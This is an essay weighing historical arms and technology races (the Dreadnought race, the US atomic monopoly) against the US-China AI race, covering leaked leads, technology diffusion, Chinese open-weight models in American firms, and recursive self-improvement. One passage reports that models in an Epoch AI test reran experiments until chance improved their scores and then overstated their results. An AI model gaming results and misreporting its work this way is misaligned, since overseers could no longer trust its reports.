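Earlier battleships carried four heavy guns and a mixture of smaller ones. HMS *Dreadnought* carried ten heavy guns, and its steam turbines made it faster than any other battleship. Britain built it in little more than a year, and Germany did not start a comparable ship until July 1907.

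The new design also greatly reduced Britain's lead over Germany. Britain had far more old-style battleships, and *Dreadnought* made all of them second-rate. Admiral John Fisher, who pushed the ship through, thought other navies would soon build ships like it anyway. He was probably right, since the US Congress had authorised two such ships in March 1905, seven months before work on *Dreadnought* began.

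Britain stayed ahead mainly by building more ships. In 1909 the Admiralty feared that Germany would have at least 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912, and after a public outcry the government ordered eight new ships instead of four. Germany had only nine by that date. By August 1914 Britain had 29 dreadnoughts, counting the faster and more lightly armoured battlecruisers, and Germany had 17. By then Germany had begun to put more of its money into its army.

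Britain's victory in the naval race with Germany was a success for competition, though its three-year technical lead had little to do with it. German dreadnoughts were as good as British ones by 1914. Britain built a larger fleet because it had more shipyards and, as an island, did not need to pay for a huge army as well. In the war that followed, that fleet let Britain blockade Germany. But winning the naval race did not prevent the war, and Germany had spent a fortune on a fleet that alarmed Britain and helped push it towards France and Russia.

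### The atomic monopoly

American officials expected to keep the atomic bomb to themselves for much longer than they did. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviets might need 20 years. In July 1949 the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviets tested their first bomb eight weeks later.

Espionage explains part of the error. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and their first bomb was a close copy. Historians usually estimate that spying saved the Soviets a year or two, so without it the monopoly might have lasted five or six years. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that this history leads the philosopher Toby Ord to expect that, even with security like that at Los Alamos, key ideas about AI would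 leak and rival developers would stay close behind.

The bomb's clearest political result was helping to end the war with Japan in the first month of the American monopoly, although historians disagree about how much the Soviet declaration of war contributed. Gains from the Soviet Union are harder to find. During the monopoly, Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin from June 1948 to May 1949. The monopoly may have deterred an attack on Western Europe, but nobody knows whether Stalin would otherwise have ordered one.

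The United States also had few bombs to threaten anyone with. It had 13 at the end of 1947 and about 50 a year later, and crews needed about two days to assemble each one. Some Americans wanted to attack before the Soviets caught up, but President Harry Truman refused.

Fuchs was less help with the hydrogen bomb, because British police arrested him in 1950, a year before American scientists found the two-stage design that worked. Soviet scientists arrived at a similar design largely on their own, and still took only three years. The American device of 1952 weighed more than 70 tonnes, far too much for any aircraft. The Soviets were the first to drop a two-stage bomb from an aeroplane, in 1955, six months before the Americans.

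For decades afterwards the United States had many more warheads than the Soviet Union, and political scientists disagree about how much this helped. Matthew Kroenig found that the side with more nuclear weapons was more likely to get its way in a crisis. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 200 military threats since 1918 and found that nuclear states were no better than others at making opponents back down.

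### The case for competition

The US government made its case for competition in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, "Winning the Race". In a passage that Arbel and Tokson quote, the plan predicts that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain economic and military benefits. It calls for less regulation, more data centres and exports of American AI to allies.

A leader can also use revenue from its current models to fund the next ones. The revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and so far in 2026 it has been growing at an annual rate of eightfold. The writer Benjamin Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that more revenue pays for more compute, which produces better models and more revenue. A company that is behind has to buy the same chips with less revenue,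 or find a government or investors to pay for them.

Talented researchers tend to go where the chips and salaries are. The think tank MacroPolo found that 42 percent of top AI researchers worked in the United States in 2022, more than in any other country. But that share was down from 59 percent in 2019, while China's had risen from 11 to 28 percent, so the attraction is not permanent.

The main advantage of building faster is that a country can do it alone. A treaty needs the rival's signature, and an embargo needs help from allies whose companies lose sales. The Cold War offers some support for building faster. The Soviet economy's own weaknesses probably held back Soviet technology more than CoCom's export controls did, and Western companies kept renewing their lead in electronics as long as they had customers and competitors.

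Supporters of this view also think that losing would be intolerable. Vice President JD Vance has warned that if America paused for safety, Americans could "find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Hegseth told the armed forces that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what people want. That is a judgement about two unknown risks, and a reader who thinks imperfect alignment is the greater one could accept the rest of the case for competition and still want to go more slowly.

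Few people propose competition alone. The Action Plan itself recommends stricter enforcement of the chip controls, and even Huang accepts some limits on sales to China.

### Leads that leak

Arbel and Tokson object that a military race in AI has no finish line. The space race had one, reaching the Moon, but a country would have to defend a military lead in AI year after year. In their view, it could make that lead permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening the rival with annihilation. The United States had a similar choice in the late 1940s, when its lead in nuclear weapons was longer than its lead in AI is now, and it did not take any of these steps to keep that lead.

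They also argue that a leader's progress helps its followers advance. Google published the transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked and was worth funding. DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, four months later.

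A follower does not always catch up so quickly. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography have lasted for decades. Both technologies depend on expensive factories and on skills that people learn only by making the product, which are much harder to copy than an AI method. This suggests that a country that wants a durable lead would do better to invest in chips, factories and power plants than in having the current top-ranked model.

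In the o1 example, DeepSeek trained R1 on a base model and chips it already had, so the four months measure only how long a well-prepared follower needed to copy one idea. A developer without the base model would have taken much longer. Leaks explain why followers stay close, but followers may still gain less than leaders, because a leader that has a model four months earlier can sell it for those four months.

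### Inventing and using

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that being first matters as much as both governments think. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he studied three industrial revolutions and found that the country that rose was the one that spread a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, most widely through its economy.

Germany dominated the world's dye industry before the First World War and led in much of chemistry, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this to America's many ordinary mechanical engineers, who brought machine tools and standard parts into one industry after another. In the 1980s Japan overtook the United States in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected Japan to become the richer country. It did not. Ding argues that American businesses made better use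 of computers, helped by universities that had trained far more software engineers.

Three cases can't settle the matter, and other causes are easy to find. The United States had a larger population than Germany and more natural resources, and Japan's economy suffered a financial crash in the early 1990s. A general-purpose technology takes decades to spread, so Ding's argument applies more to who will be stronger in 2050 than to a weapon that could matter next year.

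Ding's argument still changes what a government should measure. He found that China ranks much lower in how widely it uses technology than in how much it invents, which suggests that its strong models may overstate its power. The Action Plan partly supports his view, identifying slow adoption, especially in large organisations, as a bottleneck to benefiting from AI.

### Chinese models in American companies

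In November 2026, a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China found that American businesses, from start-ups to Fortune 500 companies, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to customise and good enough. Its examples were Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

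Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb runs the models on American computers. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer.

These companies could have bought the best models from American suppliers, but for some work they preferred models whose abilities were several months behind. This counts against the claim that whoever has the best AI will set the standards, and it fits Arbel and Tokson's argument that customers also care about cost and reliability. The committees blame part of China's progress on distillation. If they are right, that progress is also an example of Arbel and Tokson's other argument, that a leader's own work can help its competitors.

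The United States may be the main winner by Ding's measure. When an American company uses Qwen to answer its customers more cheaply, AI spreads through the American economy and Alibaba earns nothing directly. A country that wanted to hold America back would be unlikely to give it useful software.

The committees think the cost of using Chinese models will come later. They compare the models with Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress then had to spend $5 billion removing. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports their warning that removing the models could likewise take years and cost taxpayers billions. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

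The comparison with Huawei holds only in part. Replacing a model doesn't require removing equipment from towers, and a Chinese developer can't switch off a copy that runs on an American company's machines. It could withhold the next version, but the American company could then move to another supplier. The committees estimate that replacing a model can take months of work, which is inconvenient but doesn't lock a company in. Their concern about tracing is stronger, because developers can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. Hidden flaws would then be hard to find.

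The scale of the trend is unclear. The committees chose three companies as illustrations, and they admit that much of the use is difficult to track. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that American and Chinese researchers mention Chinese open models in their papers at similar rates. But American patents often mention Llama, ChatGPT and Claude and almost never mention Qwen or DeepSeek. Companies may be using the Chinese models without disclosing it in their patents, or they may be experimenting with them but selling products built on other models.

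Jin and colleagues also suggest that American law encouraged this competition. They counted how often programmers copied language-model projects on the code-sharing site GitHub to work on them. Around major American policy announcements, especially export controls, copying of projects associated with China rose by 0.143 a week per project, compared with 0.012 for American ones. This is consistent with Chinese developers turning to open models because they feared losing access to foreign technology. But Chinese companies were releasing popular models in the same years, and the Chinese government had been promoting open-source software since before the controls, so the timing alone doesn't prove the controls were responsible.

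Open models also narrow the leader's military advantage. The committees warn that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. They cite an American developer's finding that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. In Epoch AI's wider comparison, the best open-weight model scores about the same on cybersecurity as the top closed models of six or seven months before (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Anyone, including criminals, can download these open-weight models.

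### Could a lead of months be decisive?

The case that such a short lead could be decisive depends on recursive self-improvement. It runs in four steps:

1. AI does enough AI research to speed it up.
2. Each better model speeds up research further, by more than the remaining problems slow it down.
3. The leader keeps its best models private, so that followers can't copy them.
4. The leader turns its advantage into lasting power before a follower reaches the same stage.

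A nine-month lead normally means nine months of progress. If the leader's research runs ten times as fast, the same lead means 90 months of ordinary progress, or seven and a half years. The follower may still reach each point nine months after the leader, but in the meantime the gap between the two countries would be like that between armies with equipment made seven and a half years apart.

Rhodium Group describes self-improvement as a spectrum that runs from using AI to write code, which developers have done for years, to AI that builds its successors without human help. The second is not yet possible. Huang and others in the industry, unlike Anthropic, regard it as just another step in AI's normal development.

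The best evidence for the first step appeared in November 2026. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic, with access to internal data and about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

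The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders also can't check most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the most informative evidence because it could "accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic therefore seems to share Arbel and Tokson's belief that knowledge leaks.

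Doubling the pace of progress takes a much larger increase in research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Suppose that better algorithms and more training compute normally contribute half of AI progress each. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of chips is fixed, tripling the output takes nine times as much work. In general:

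*increase in research work = (2 × overall speed-up − 1)²*

By this formula, quadrupling the pace of progress would take 49 times as much research work, and a tenfold speed-up would take 361 times as much. The true figures would be higher, because researchers find the easiest improvements first. Cotra estimates that AI is already multiplying the work of Anthropic's researchers by about ten, close to the twelvefold gain staff report informally.

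Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound very quickly, since AI that has already multiplied research work by ten may soon multiply it by far more. But the formula also implies that a shortage of chips reduces each gain. If experiments limit the pace of research, the country with more compute will accelerate more, which strengthens the case for relying on chip controls rather than clever researchers.

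METR's estimate persuaded some forecasters. The AI Futures Project now expects AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Previously, even its most bullish forecaster had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis too.

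AI working alone has produced less impressive results in tests. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both reran almost identical experiments until chance produced a better score, then overstated their results. Newer models that probably knew the human method still failed to match it, so the models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

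These results are compatible with METR's. Epoch AI tested whether public models could do a whole project by themselves, while METR looked at people working with stronger models that Anthropic had not released. An assistant that can't run a laboratory may still save the staff a lot of time. But the second step of the argument depends on the acceleration continuing, and people may become the bottleneck. Kwa, a METR researcher, considers the case where only coding gets faster. If other work takes half of a team's time, even instant coding can only double its output.

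Judgement may be one such bottleneck. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In METR's original results that length doubled about every four months, and the new results show rapid gains continuing on tasks with checkable answers. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's measure with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the forecast lengths were 33 times those observed at OpenAI and 41 times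 those observed at Google. Real work is messier than a test, though the same models may handle it better within a year.

The third step assumes a clear leader, and in October 2026 there was none. On Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, models from Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first, with Google close behind. The index covers only released models, so one company could be further ahead in private. The United States may have a lead of months while no American company has one, and a company that delays a release to protect its secrets gives domestic competitors a chance to take its customers. The company also has to keep its secrets from spies. AI companies' networks are easier to enter than Los Alamos was, and Arbel and Tokson think the pressure to race makes security worse.

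Almost no evidence bears on the fourth step. Even if a model designs a better weapon, factories still have to make it and soldiers have to learn to use it. In 1948 the United States had atomic bombs but could have delivered only a few dozen. Cyberattacks don't need factories, so they are the most plausible way to turn a short lead into power. But Arbel and Tokson doubt that AI could neutralise China's nuclear weapons, because many of the systems that control them are not connected to any network.
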